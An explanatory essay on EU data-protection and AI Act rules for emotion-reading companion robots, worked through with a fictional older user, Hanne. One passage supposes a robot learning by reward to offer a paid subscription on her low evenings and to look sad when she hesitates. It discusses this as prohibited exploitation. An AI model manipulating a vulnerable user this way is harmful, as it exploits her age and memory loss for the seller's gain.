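# Informed consent and data protection for socially assistive robots that adapt to users' emotions and behaviour

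## What these robots record and how they adapt

A socially assistive robot helps people mainly through social contact. It talks, gestures, reminds and encourages, and does little or no physical work. *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2005) introduced this definition and distinguished these robots from those that assist by touch, such as an arm that moves a patient's limb, and those that socialise purely to entertain.

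Many socially assistive robots now adapt to individual users by recording their speech, faces, habits and moods, storing some of this data, and drawing conclusions from it. Data protection law covers these activities, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the EU. Collecting and using this data also complicates consent, since users are often old, ill or very young.

Companions for older people are probably the most familiar socially assistive robots. Paro, a robotic seal, has kept people with dementia company for years, and newer models hold conversations. Sweatman (2026) reports in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* that some US states subsidise robot companions through public health-care programmes. Coaching robots encourage healthy habits. Associated Press' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Robbie, which rolls into a New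 Hampshire couple's living room several times a day and asks whether they want to exercise. Therapists use robots with autistic children for role-play and social practice, sometimes mainly to help the child get on with the therapist. There are also AI toys, such as the rabbit in Talker News' *Can a robot rabbit toy that uses AI help combat loneliness?* (2026), which is for lonely older people as much as for children.

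*Improving through Interaction* (2026) justifies adaptation on practical grounds, since developers cannot build a separate robot for every user. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, distinguish three ways of fitting a robot to people. In customisation, the user changes a setting, such as the voice. In adaptation, the robot reacts to the situation, for instance by turning towards whoever is speaking, and need not remember anyone. In personalisation, the system learns about a particular person and keeps a model of them that it updates over time. Real robots mix all three, but personalisation matters most for data protection because it requires a lasting record.

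### An example, and the GDPR's names for the people in it

Hanne is a fictional 81-year-old with mild memory loss who lives alone in an EU country. On her kitchen table is a small robot with a camera and a microphone. It keeps a memory of their conversations and sends what she says to a company's servers, where a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) writes the robot's replies. When the software classifies her mood as low, the robot alerts her daughter.

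Almost everything in this arrangement is personal data, which the GDPR defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. *Classification of personal data used by personalised robot companions*, by Riches, Koay and Holthaus, quotes this definition from the UK's version of the GDPR, and the EU original has the same wording. The information need not be secret or carry a name. A voice recording counts if someone could work out whose voice it is. The GDPR calls the person whom the data concern the data subject. Hanne is a data subject, and so are her daughter, whose phone number the robot holds, and the neighbour who drops in for coffee and talks within range of the microphone. People like the neighbour, whom a robot records although they are not its users, are called bystanders.

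The controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are used. The maker of Hanne's robot is the controller because it chose to store conversations and send alerts. If a care home had installed the robot and chosen what it should monitor, the care home would be a controller, alone or jointly with the maker. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. The company that runs the language model is a processor as long as it only returns replies. If it uses Hanne's conversations to train its own products, it becomes a controller for that use.

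These roles depend on how someone sets the robot up as well as on what the maker sold. Mannheim, Edan and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing personalization and privacy*, interviewed 18 developers and researchers who work on robots for older people. One company director described a robot that recognises speech and faces entirely offline; a buyer who connects it to the internet becomes responsible for managing whatever data it then stores. Mannheim and colleagues sort robots by whether they store personal data and whether they go online. A robot that does neither cannot recognise its user from one session to the next. Hanne's robot does both, which gives it the most scope for personalisation and the most legal and privacy problems.

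### From sensor to profile

Andriella and colleagues divide the workings of a personalising robot into what it observes, what it infers and what it changes. *HARMONI* (Malécot, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for nursing homes and connected to a robot called Mirokai, and shows these stages in more detail. Suppose Hanne's robot works the same way, and one evening she tells it, "I'm fine, I suppose."

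These robots start by recording video and sound, the **sensor signal**. HARMONI saves this signal as short recordings, and its developers consider this one of the privacy problems they still want to fix.

Software then extracts **features**, which are measurements it can compute with. HARMONI finds the faces in the picture, checks whose lips are moving to identify the speaker, and turns the speech into text. It also converts the speaker's face into a list of numbers and compares that list with those in its database. On 45 test videos with six different people, it picked the right speaker about 90% of the time and retrieved the right profile about 98% of the time. Misidentifying one speaker in ten is a lot in a shared room, because when Hanne's sister visits and complains about her knees, HARMONI may save the complaint in Hanne's profile.

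The system estimates the speaker's age, gender and emotion from the picture, sound and text. These estimates are the **inferred state**. The system produces the label "low mood" at this step, although Hanne said she was fine.

The robot adapts using a **user profile**, a stored set of facts, inferences and learned preferences. A language model searches what Hanne says and records anything that looks like a fact about her. How reliably it does this depends heavily on the model. Malécot and colleagues tested several on existing dialogues containing known facts. GPT-4o extracted nothing from 2% of the turns that held something worth noting, Gemma 3 27B from 24%, and Llama 3 70B from 91%. All three are well behind today's models, so the spread is more informative than the exact figures. When 20 people aged 65 to 91 tried the system, it could not retain exact appointment times, the detail that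 matters most for someone in Hanne's condition, and recorded "soon" instead.

The **choice of action** comes from a separate request to the language model, which runs while the other request is still updating Hanne's profile. The model writes a reply using the parts of the profile relevant to what she just said. A robot can also come closer, look away, wait longer before speaking or, in Hanne's case, message her daughter.

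The sensors also record Hanne's reaction, such as whether she smiles, answers, falls silent or leaves the room, and the system uses this **feedback** as evidence of whether the action worked. Andriella and colleagues want robots to detect when a user model is out of date, for example because recent behaviour contradicts it, and then to ask the user or revise the model. Without such a check, a robot could keep adapting to Hanne as she was in the month after a funeral.

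The people Mannheim and colleagues interviewed named 41 types of data that such robots use, in nine groups. Video and the user's acceptance or rejection of the robot came up most often, with ten mentions each. The list also includes sleep, eating, grip pressure, eye contact and "family time". Each type can include many variables, so there may be hundreds of strands of data about one person. A product manager said of his company's robot that "everything, everything, everything is saved". These accounts are recollections, not an audit of logs. Practice also clearly varies, since one researcher had deliberately kept her robot from recording anything and used a separate, visible camera.

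The robot's data can be sorted by how it obtained them. Given data are what someone supplies, observed data are what the sensors pick up, and inferred data are conclusions the system draws.

| About | Given | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | "I slept badly" | Movement in the kitchen at 3 a.m. | Sleep problems |
| Family | The daughter's name and number | How often she visits, and for how long | Lonely |
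| Mood | "I'm fine, I suppose" | Flat tone, no smile | Low mood |
| Memory | "Mild memory loss", typed in by the daughter | The same question four times in one evening | Memory getting worse |

As the last row shows, "given" data can come from someone other than the user. One researcher told Mannheim and colleagues that the profile contains information either from carers or from the robot's earlier interactions. All three columns contain personal data, and some entries, especially those about health, come under stricter rules. Hanne can correct a wrong phone number and could guess that a camera records her movements, but she can't know that the profile contains the word "lonely" unless someone shows it to her. HARMONI's screen displays the updated profile, so whether users can see such entries depends on how the system is designed.

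### A rule that learns from smiles

Profiles do not consist only of words. Suppose Hanne's robot can tell a joke, play music or suggest a phone call in the evening, and keeps a number between 0 and 1 for each, a running estimate of how well it goes down with her. A common way to update such a number comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns from rewards:

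Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the current estimate for the action the robot has just taken. The reward r is 1 if the camera software detects a smile and 0 if it does not. The learning rate α sets how far one evening can shift the estimate. If the estimate for jokes is 0.40, α is 0.1, and the software detects a smile after a joke, the new estimate is 0.40 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.46. Without a smile, it would be 0.36. If the estimate for music is 0.44 and the robot picks the action with the highest estimate, that one smile means Hanne will hear a joke tomorrow instead of music.

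Each time, the rule keeps nine tenths of the old value and adds one tenth of the new reward. Q is therefore a weighted average of every reaction the robot has scored, with recent ones counting most. Tonight's smile has a weight of 0.1, and ten jokes later its weight is still about 0.035.

The number 0.46 has meaning only because it is stored under Hanne's profile, where it records how she has responded to jokes and determines how the robot treats her. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, because information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. Hanne's 0.46 relates to her in all three ways, and it remains stored even if the video of the smile is deleted.

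The reward r is the output of a detector, so over many evenings Q drifts towards the share of occasions on which the software reports a smile, which may not match her enjoyment. If Hanne loves the music but listens with her eyes closed and without smiling, and smiles politely at every second joke, the robot will settle on jokes.

### How well machines read emotion

Everything a robot does after inferring a user's emotional state depends on that inference, which researchers have tested fairly hard in the past two years. Words seem to be the most informative channel for a talking robot. Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, recorded people doing computerised brain exercises with an on-screen coach that a hidden experimenter operated. Their earlier recordings were of older adults, some with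 mild cognitive impairment, which is close to Hanne's situation, and the new ones are of 52 young adults. Annotators marked the emotions, and models then predicted their intensity. For the young group, the average agreement between prediction and annotation was 0.25 from text, 0.18 from voice and 0.13 from the face, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Combining all three channels gave 0.25, hardly better than text alone.

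Those are low scores. Older adults were easier to predict, which Fournier and colleagues put down to steadier ways of expressing emotion. But the label that a low-mood alert needs most was in trouble before any model touched the data: in the young group, annotators' agreement on whether a clip showed sadness was not reliably better than chance. (Students doing brain exercises are seldom sad, so this is a hard place to look for it.)

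Fournier and colleagues also trained models on one age group and tested them on the other. Models that learned emotion labels from older adults did no better than chance on young adults, and the reverse test was inconclusive. Ratings of how the person appraises the situation, such as how pleasant it is and how well they can cope with it, transferred better. A maker who wants the models to work across age groups might therefore store "seems to be struggling with this" in the profile rather than "annoyed".

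Text carries most of the emotional signal, but it too becomes less reliable in old age, because the robot must first turn speech into text and makes more errors with older voices. For Chinese, *WildElder* (2025) reports error rates that are fairly steady between ages 70 and 85, then rise, and are highest between 90 and 95. The system got about 10% of characters wrong for women and 17% for men. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), a newer test, still finds worse results for older speakers in both English and Chinese. Hanne is under 85 now, but she may pass that age while still using her robot.

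Emotion recognition from voice can look much more accurate. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) gave recorded speech to language models that accept sound. The best model named the right emotion up to 91% of the time on acted sentences whose wording makes the emotion explicit. Jing and Laban also measured the mismatch between the words and tone of each utterance. When the models had the sound to work with, they were more likely to make mistakes as the mismatch grew, whether the speech was acted, conversational or spontaneous. A mood detector would be most useful for remarks with such a mismatch, such as "I'm fine, I suppose" in a flat voice, because anyone can understand "I feel awful".

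The effect of age on emotion recognition has been studied most in faces. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) tested five openly available models on 2,052 posed photographs of 171 adults. Every model was less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on young adults, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. Human judges also did worse on the older faces, by 8.6 points. Some models had particular trouble with older people's neutral expressions, which a robot's camera at home will record for most of the evening. Two models trained on AffectNet, a large collection of internet photographs, recognised more than 90% of young neutral faces but only about 30% of older ones, and they read 62% of the older neutral faces as sad or angry. Human accuracy on neutral faces was 11 points lower for the older group than for the young one.

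Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, also found that age differences were concentrated in neutral, sad and angry expressions. An earlier benchmark of four commercial systems, which Wang cites, likewise found that they performed worst on older adults. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three studies took their older faces from one database, in which 57 older people posed in a studio. Spontaneous expressions at home could be easier or harder to recognise.

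It is still unclear why the models do worse on older faces. *Remembering past emotions* notes that folds and wrinkles around the eyes can be mistaken for a frown or a smile, and that glasses hide the brow. Wang's results suggest that these are not the main cause. When she retrained only the models' final step, which turns measurements into a label, on older faces, the age gap fell from between 11 and 21 points to 4 or less. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also improved results for older people by taking age into account in training. Fournier's finding that older adults were easier to predict fits a training-data explanation too, since those models had learned from older adults. A maker could probably fix the problem, but would have to record more older people to do so.

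Better training on healthy 80-year-olds would not account for Hanne's memory loss. In *AI-Assisted Analysis of Spontaneous Affective Facial Responses for Cognitive Status Assessment*, older adults with lower cognitive scores reacted more slowly to emotional videos, and their expressions matched the emotion less well. If the robot checks for a smile in the two seconds after a joke, Hanne's may arrive too late and count as a zero. The study is exploratory and does not present the delay as a diagnosis. Still, the delay could also hint at her cognitive decline, so the camera collects information about her health even if no one asked for it.

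Including Hanne's age, 81, in her profile may bias a language model towards expecting negative feelings before she has said anything. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models that handle both pictures and text, asking them to rate how pleasant an image would feel to a viewer. With no age given, the models' ratings closely followed average human ratings. When the prompt described an older viewer, 16 of the 17 rated the images as less pleasant on average than they did for a young one. Older people's actual ratings did not follow that pattern. On 54 sensitive images that people had rated as pleasant, the "older" prompt lowered the models' scores by 0.845 points, while older participants rated the images 0.443 points higher than younger ones did.

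### What the errors do to an alert

Even a much better detector than these would produce many false alerts, because most people are not in a low mood on most evenings. Suppose Hanne is low on 10 evenings out of 100, and the robot detects 80% of those and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 90. These figures are illustrative and rather generous to the robot.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
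| Low mood | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ordinary evening | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Over the 100 evenings, the daughter receives 17 alerts, and 9 of them are wrong. An advertisement could truthfully call this system 89% accurate, because it classifies 89 of the evenings correctly. If the false-alarm rate were 30%, which is about how often the AffectNet models misclassify an older person's neutral face as sad, she would receive 35 alerts, and 27 would be wrong. If detection stayed at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for nine in ten alerts to be right.

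Over an evening, a robot has more to go on than a single photograph, and a sensible maker would pool many video frames with Hanne's words and tone before alerting anyone. Pooling evens out random errors but does little about systematic ones. If the software misreads the shape of Hanne's face at rest, it will misread it in every frame. A maker also cannot just act on the confident readings, because for three of Wang's five models the confidence scores matched actual accuracy less well on older faces. Older people in the HARMONI trials reported how usable and satisfying they found the system, but the trials did not check whether it had read their moods correctly.

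The feedback step can then reinforce the error. The daughter receives a false alert, worries and phones. Hanne is delighted to hear from her and smiles. If the maker also applies the rule from the joke example to alerts, the robot records r = 1 and becomes more likely to send another alert.

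## Which uses the law allows, on what ground, and which it bars

The maker of Hanne's robot needs a lawful ground for everything it does with her data, including sending those alerts, whether or not they are correct. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful grounds, and four of them matter for a robot in a private home. The maker may have Hanne's consent, or it may need the data to perform a contract with her or to protect someone's life, which the GDPR calls "vital interests". It may also have a legitimate interest, such as improving its product, that Hanne's own interests and rights do not outweigh. The other two grounds, a legal obligation and a public task, mostly apply to employers and public bodies.

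Article 9 forbids any use of special category data unless one of its exceptions applies. In 2023 the Court of Justice confirmed (C-667/21, about a German medical assessment service) that a controller using health data must satisfy both Article 6 and Article 9. The exceptions include explicit consent, meaning consent in an express statement, and care by health professionals, but not legitimate interests or an ordinary contract. The maker's legal ground therefore depends on whether the label "low mood" is special category data. If it is, the maker almost certainly needs Hanne's explicit consent; otherwise, it can argue that its interest in a better product is enough.

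### When a feeling is special category data

The Article 9 list covers health, sex life and sexual orientation, ethnic origin, politics, religion or belief, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a person. It does not include emotion. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *EU law and emotion data*, argue that because the list is exhaustive, emotional data never get extra protection as such, however intimate they are.

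On this view, only the raw data can qualify. Heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance are health data, because a GDPR recital (an explanatory paragraph) includes information about a person's "physiological or biomedical state". Facial expressions, tone of voice and wording are not health data. A robot that detects Hanne's fear with a pulse sensor would therefore fall under Article 9, but one that detects it with a camera would not. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga see this as a gap and want the law to protect emotional data specifically.

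In the GDPR, "biometric" data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour that allow software to identify them, and Article 9 covers such data only when identification is the purpose. Software that matches Hanne's face to a stored profile, as HARMONI does, identifies her and needs an Article 9 exception. Software that measures the corners of her mouth to see whether she is smiling does not identify her, even if it uses the same video frame. *Household Social Robots* (Pusztahelyi and Stefán, 2022) describes the data such robots collect as mostly special biometric data, which is an overstatement for any robot that does not recognise faces or voices.

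Face recognition also affects the neighbour who comes for coffee, because the robot has to measure her face and compare it before it can tell that she isn't Hanne. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national data protection authorities, discusses a similar case in its guidelines on video devices. A hotel that scans every arrival to spot VIP guests needs explicit consent from everyone it scans. A robot could avoid the problem by asking who is there.

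Rulings by the Court of Justice make it hard to argue that emotion falls outside Article 9. In C-184/20 (2022), Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to file a declaration of interests, which an ethics commission would put online with the name of his spouse or partner. The Court held that Article 9 covered the name, although names are not on its list, because readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. In C-21/23, *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court classed the orders as health data, even where it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine. Its Advocate General, who advises the judges, had thought that the orders revealed too little, since people also buy medicines for others or just in case.

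The third ruling concerned Facebook's tracking of people on other websites (C-252/21, 2023). The Court held that Article 9 applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the controller was not looking for it. That matters for a detector as unreliable as Hanne's. If her profile records "low mood" on 17 evenings and the same question asked four times in one night, a reader can deduce depression or dementia at least as easily as an illness from an order for cough syrup. The maker cannot escape Article 9 by showing that nine of the 17 labels are wrong, or that it only wanted to choose better jokes. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga do not discuss C-184/20, and *Lindenapotheke* came after their article.

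Still, none of the three rulings is about emotion, and not every feeling reveals something about health. The label "amused", stored after a joke, does not, and if Article 9 covered it, it would cover nearly every conversation. The sensible test is probably whether someone could draw conclusions about a person's health from the data. By that test, Hanne's value of 0.46 for jokes is ordinary personal data. "Low mood" in an alert is health data, and so is a year of daily mood scores, even if the maker never analyses them.

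Makers will find it hard to separate sensitive data from ordinary data. In the Facebook case the Court also held that when a controller collects the two together and cannot separate them, Article 9 covers the whole set. An evening's recording from Hanne's kitchen is such a set, so a careful maker would treat all of it as special category data.

### Five uses of the same robot

Suppose Hanne bought the robot herself and no care service is involved.

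| Use | Article 6 ground | Article 9 exception | Does the maker need consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Contract with Hanne | None needed for bin day; explicit consent for tablets and clinic visits | Only for reminders that reveal something about her health |
| Mood inference | Consent; at most legitimate interests for a passing reaction, such as a smile | Explicit consent once the label bears on her mental health | Yes, in practice |
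| Alerts to the daughter | Consent | Explicit consent | Yes |
| Fall detection | Contract, if she signed up for it; vital interests for the emergency call | Explicit consent for the monitoring; vital interests if she is unconscious | Yes for the monitoring, no for the call |
| Training the maker's models | Consent or legitimate interests | Explicit consent | Yes for anything about her health, and often for the rest because of the ePrivacy rule below |

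The contract ground covers only a contract with the person whose data the controller uses. If Hanne's daughter had ordered the robot and accepted the terms, the maker could not rely on that contract for Hanne's data. It would need Hanne's consent or a legitimate interest, even to remind her of bin day. In the Facebook case, the Court held that the use must also be "objectively indispensable" to the purpose of the contract, and it doubted that personalised content passed this test. A robot maker has a better argument than Facebook, because people do buy coaching robots for the coaching, and the EDPB accepts that personalisation can be an intrinsic part of some services. But mood inference probably fails the test, because a robot that chatted with Hanne and reminded her of appointments without rating her mood would still be a working companion.

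Most entries in the Article 9 column are explicit consent because Hanne's arrangement is purely commercial. In a care home, staff who owe a duty of professional secrecy may use health data to provide health or social care if national law or a contract with a health professional gives them a basis for it. Tablet reminders and fall detection would usually fit this exception, but training the robot maker's models would not.

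Fall detection needs separate legal grounds for the monitoring and the emergency call. The vital-interests exception in Article 9 applies only when a person is physically or legally unable to consent. It therefore covers an alarm while Hanne lies unconscious on the floor, but not the months in which the camera monitored her as she made coffee, when the maker could have asked for her consent.

Alerts need Hanne's consent, whoever pays for the robot. The daughter's phone number is her own personal data, and legitimate interests should be enough for the maker to store it, since she expects the calls.

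Makers rely most on legitimate interests when they train models. In Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB accepts this in principle, on three conditions. The controller must have a real and lawful interest, need personal data to pursue it, and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned, including what they could reasonably expect. Someone who tells a kitchen robot about her late husband probably does not expect a model to learn from it. Even if the maker's interest outweighs theirs, legitimate interests satisfy only Article 6. Hanne's remarks about her sleep and memory are still health data, so without explicit consent the maker would have to filter them out before training, which is hard to do reliably with free conversation.

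Consent also does not allow a maker to collect whatever might be useful. Whatever the lawful ground, the GDPR's data minimisation rule lets controllers collect only what their purpose requires. Pusztahelyi and Stefán argue that this rule only slightly limits companion robots, because they need so much data to work well. This fairly describes the pressure on developers, but to learn which jokes Hanne likes, the robot needs only a 1 or a 0 each evening, which it can compute on the spot before deleting the video.

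Because the legal answer differs from use to use, the software has to keep the uses separate, so that Hanne can accept the reminders and refuse the training. This separation is easiest to arrange early. *Privacy Considerations for Socially Assistive Robots* (Weng and Pagallo, 2024) treats privacy as a task for the robot's whole life cycle, from its design to its use in care settings and at home.

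### Reading data from the robot, and the household exemption

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law behind cookie banners, also requires anyone who stores information on a user's device, or reads information from it, to get the user's consent first, whether or not the information is personal. The EDPB counts connected household objects as devices, so the rule applies to Hanne's robot. Consent is not needed when the storage or reading is technically necessary to transmit a message or strictly necessary to provide a service the user has expressly requested.

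The robot provides a service Hanne asked for when it sends her question to the language model and plays back the answer. Uploading recordings so that the maker can train models is not part of that service, so the maker needs her consent, even if legitimate interests would have satisfied the GDPR. The GDPR's limits on reuse still apply if the maker argues that training involves no new access to the device because the robot had already sent the recording to its servers to get an answer. Unless a specific law provides for it, a controller may reuse data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one or the person consents.

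Hanne herself has none of these duties, because the GDPR does not apply to people engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". She needs no lawful ground to let a robot film her kitchen, and her daughter needs none to read the alerts. In *Ryneš* (2014), however, the Court refused this exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath. The daughter would probably lose it too if she publicly posted a clip of her mother's conversations.

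The exemption never covers the maker, because the GDPR expressly applies to companies that supply the means for household recording. The neighbour can therefore ask the maker what the robot recorded of her. If she mentions her chemotherapy, the maker holds health data about someone who has not consented, and no Article 9 exception obviously fits. The robot could immediately delete all speech from unfamiliar voices, but it would have to compare each voice with Hanne's to identify them, which raises the same problem as in the hotel.

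### What consent cannot make lawful

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 5 bans some uses outright, including AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the systems are intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to inference from biometric data, which the AI Act defines more broadly than the GDPR does, because the data need not allow anyone to be identified. It therefore also covers face and voice analysis that falls outside Article 9 of the GDPR. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

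Article 5 would bar an insurance company from using a break-room robot to estimate employees' stress from face and voice and then suggest a breathing exercise or a walk, because the robot would be inferring emotions from biometric data in a workplace. The ban would apply even if using the robot were voluntary and every user signed a consent form, since Article 5 makes no exception for people who agree.

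The company's strongest argument would be the medical exception, since stress damages health. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the bans (2025), which do not bind the courts, that exception is narrow. It does not cover general monitoring of stress at work, or even systems meant to detect burnout or depression there. A medical device that a doctor uses to treat a particular employee might qualify. Software that detects drowsiness in a forklift driver falls outside the ban because the AI Act does not count fatigue or pain as emotions.

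The company could also keep the robot and drop the face and voice analysis. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, so the robot could ask people how they are and work from typed answers. Transcribed speech should be treated the same way, though that is less certain. The company might not lose much, since voice and face added little to words in Fournier and colleagues' experiment. The GDPR would still apply, and a record of which employees are stressed is very likely health data.

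The ban applies to schools in the same way, so a robot that reads pupils' faces for boredom is illegal. A therapist may use an emotion-reading robot with an autistic child in a clinic, but the same robot would need a genuine medical purpose in a classroom.

In care homes, the ban protects carers, who are at work, but not residents. A robot that estimates the emotion of whoever is speaking, as HARMONI does, would also estimate the nurse's, so the home would have to restrict the emotion software to residents. One could argue that Hanne's kitchen is also a workplace for her home help.

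Two other bans cover every setting, including Hanne's home. One prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

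Suppose the robot learns that Hanne agrees to things more readily on low evenings, so it offers her the premium subscription then and looks sad when she hesitates. Her age and memory loss are vulnerabilities of the kind the ban covers. The maker need not have planned any of this, because the effect on her behaviour is enough. The robot could learn the same tactic by itself under a rule like the one for jokes, if the reward were purchases instead of smiles.

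The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. A €10-a-month subscription would probably not meet it, but draining her savings would. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga criticised the draft Act for ignoring economic harm, and the final version does cover serious financial harm. They also expected harm to be hard to prove, which is still a fair worry. For smaller cases, EU consumer law may be more useful because it prohibits unfair commercial practices aimed at people who are vulnerable because of age or infirmity, and it does not require significant harm.

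### Which AI Act rules already apply

The AI Act takes effect in stages. An amending regulation moved some of the dates and, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on inferring emotions at work and in education, on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 |
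| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, or that one is reading their emotions | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

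*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the dates for the new bans and the postponed high-risk rules. Enforcement of the older bans widened only recently. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement.

The postponement matters for Hanne because Annex III lists emotion recognition wherever the Act does not ban it. Some listed systems can avoid the high-risk rules by showing that they pose no significant risk, but a system that profiles people cannot, and a personalising robot works by profiling. From December 2027 the maker will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is for its intended groups. The maker could then hardly avoid disclosing an age gap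 like the one Wang measured. Robots on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The later date may apply to a robot that is also a machine, a toy or a medical device. For machinery, KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the requirements for high-risk AI will in future appear only in the EU's Machinery Regulation. Makers who are unsure of their robot's category can consult the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, which Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes.

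### The Replika decision

The nearest enforcement precedent concerns Replika, an app in which people talk to an AI friend. Its maker, the American company Luka, promoted it as good for users' mood and emotional well-being. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop using Italian users' data because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In its final decision, on 10 April 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million.

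The Garante found that Luka had not identified the lawful ground for each of its operations. The privacy policy was also inadequate, and Luka could not check users' ages, although it said that the app was not for minors. Luka added age checks after the 2023 order, but the Garante found these deficient too. It told Luka to make its practices comply with the GDPR and opened a separate inquiry into the training of the model behind the app. Italian law gave Luka, as a foreign company, 60 days to appeal to an ordinary court, or to settle for half the fine if it complied.

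The finding on lawful grounds matters most for a robot maker, because a general reference to "consent and contract" in a privacy policy is not enough. The maker has to identify a lawful ground for each use, as in the table for Hanne. The precedent is less helpful on emotional data, because the fine did not depend on whether conversations about feelings are special category data.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

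In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The part on AI became the regulation that postponed the high-risk rules, but the part that would amend the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive is still only a proposal. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the European Parliament must settle its own before the two can negotiate. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament to do so in February 2027. This now looks optimistic, because members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts (noyb, *Ranking*, 2026), and in December the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the largest party group had paused the talks.

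The change that would matter most to robot makers is a new Article 88bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, explains that it would let controllers rely on legitimate interests, without asking for consent, when they develop or operate an AI system. It would therefore cover the robot's everyday conversations with Hanne as well as the training of models on them. The governments' draft still opposed such an article in April, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but they later accepted it.

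In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls the article "digital expropriation" and predicts that AI companies' profits would typically override people's rights. KIberblick points out that the controller would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, and that they could object. KIberblick's reading seems closer to how the article would work, since the article refers back to the existing ground in Article 6. But makers would no longer have to argue that AI development is a legitimate interest, and Hanne would have to object after the fact, which she could do only if she knew that the training was happening.

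Article 88bis would not remove the need for an Article 9 exception. The governments want to add a narrow exception for AI, covering sensitive data that end up in training material incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's output and away from third parties. A robot designed to infer low mood does not collect health data incidentally, so its maker would still need explicit consent.

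Hanne's passing remark about her knees is harder to classify. An earlier draft, described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, excluded anything collected through prompts, meaning what users tell the system. If the final law does the same, everything she says to the robot would fall outside the exception.

Other changes would affect robots less directly. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments kept the GDPR's definition of personal data and would allow the use of sensitive data for biometric verification. In the Commission's version, this means confirming that a person is who they claim to be, when that person has sole control of the biometric data or the means of verification. A robot that stores Hanne's face only on the device and under her control might qualify,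 but a search through a database of faces, like HARMONI's, would not.

The governments would also keep the consent rule for reading data from devices but add exceptions, such as for the device's security and for anonymous usage statistics. Users could refuse with one click, and the company would have to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. Member states would have 24 months to put these device rules into national law.

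## What users must be told, and when

Hanne can refuse or object to a use of her data only if she knows about it, so the GDPR requires the maker to inform her even if she doesn't ask. Article 13 lists what the maker must tell her about data it collects from her. Article 14 does the same for data it gets from other sources, such as the words "mild memory loss" that her daughter typed in.

Article 12 of the GDPR requires the information to be concise, easy to find and in plain language. The maker must provide it in writing or by other means, such as on a screen. A robot can also read the notice aloud, but speech alone is enough only if the user asks for it.

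### What the notice has to contain

The maker must give users its name and contact details, and those of its data protection officer (the person who oversees its use of personal data) if it has one. Hanne may never have heard of the maker, since she may think of the robot as something from a shop. If a care home chose what the robot monitors, residents need the care home's name as well.

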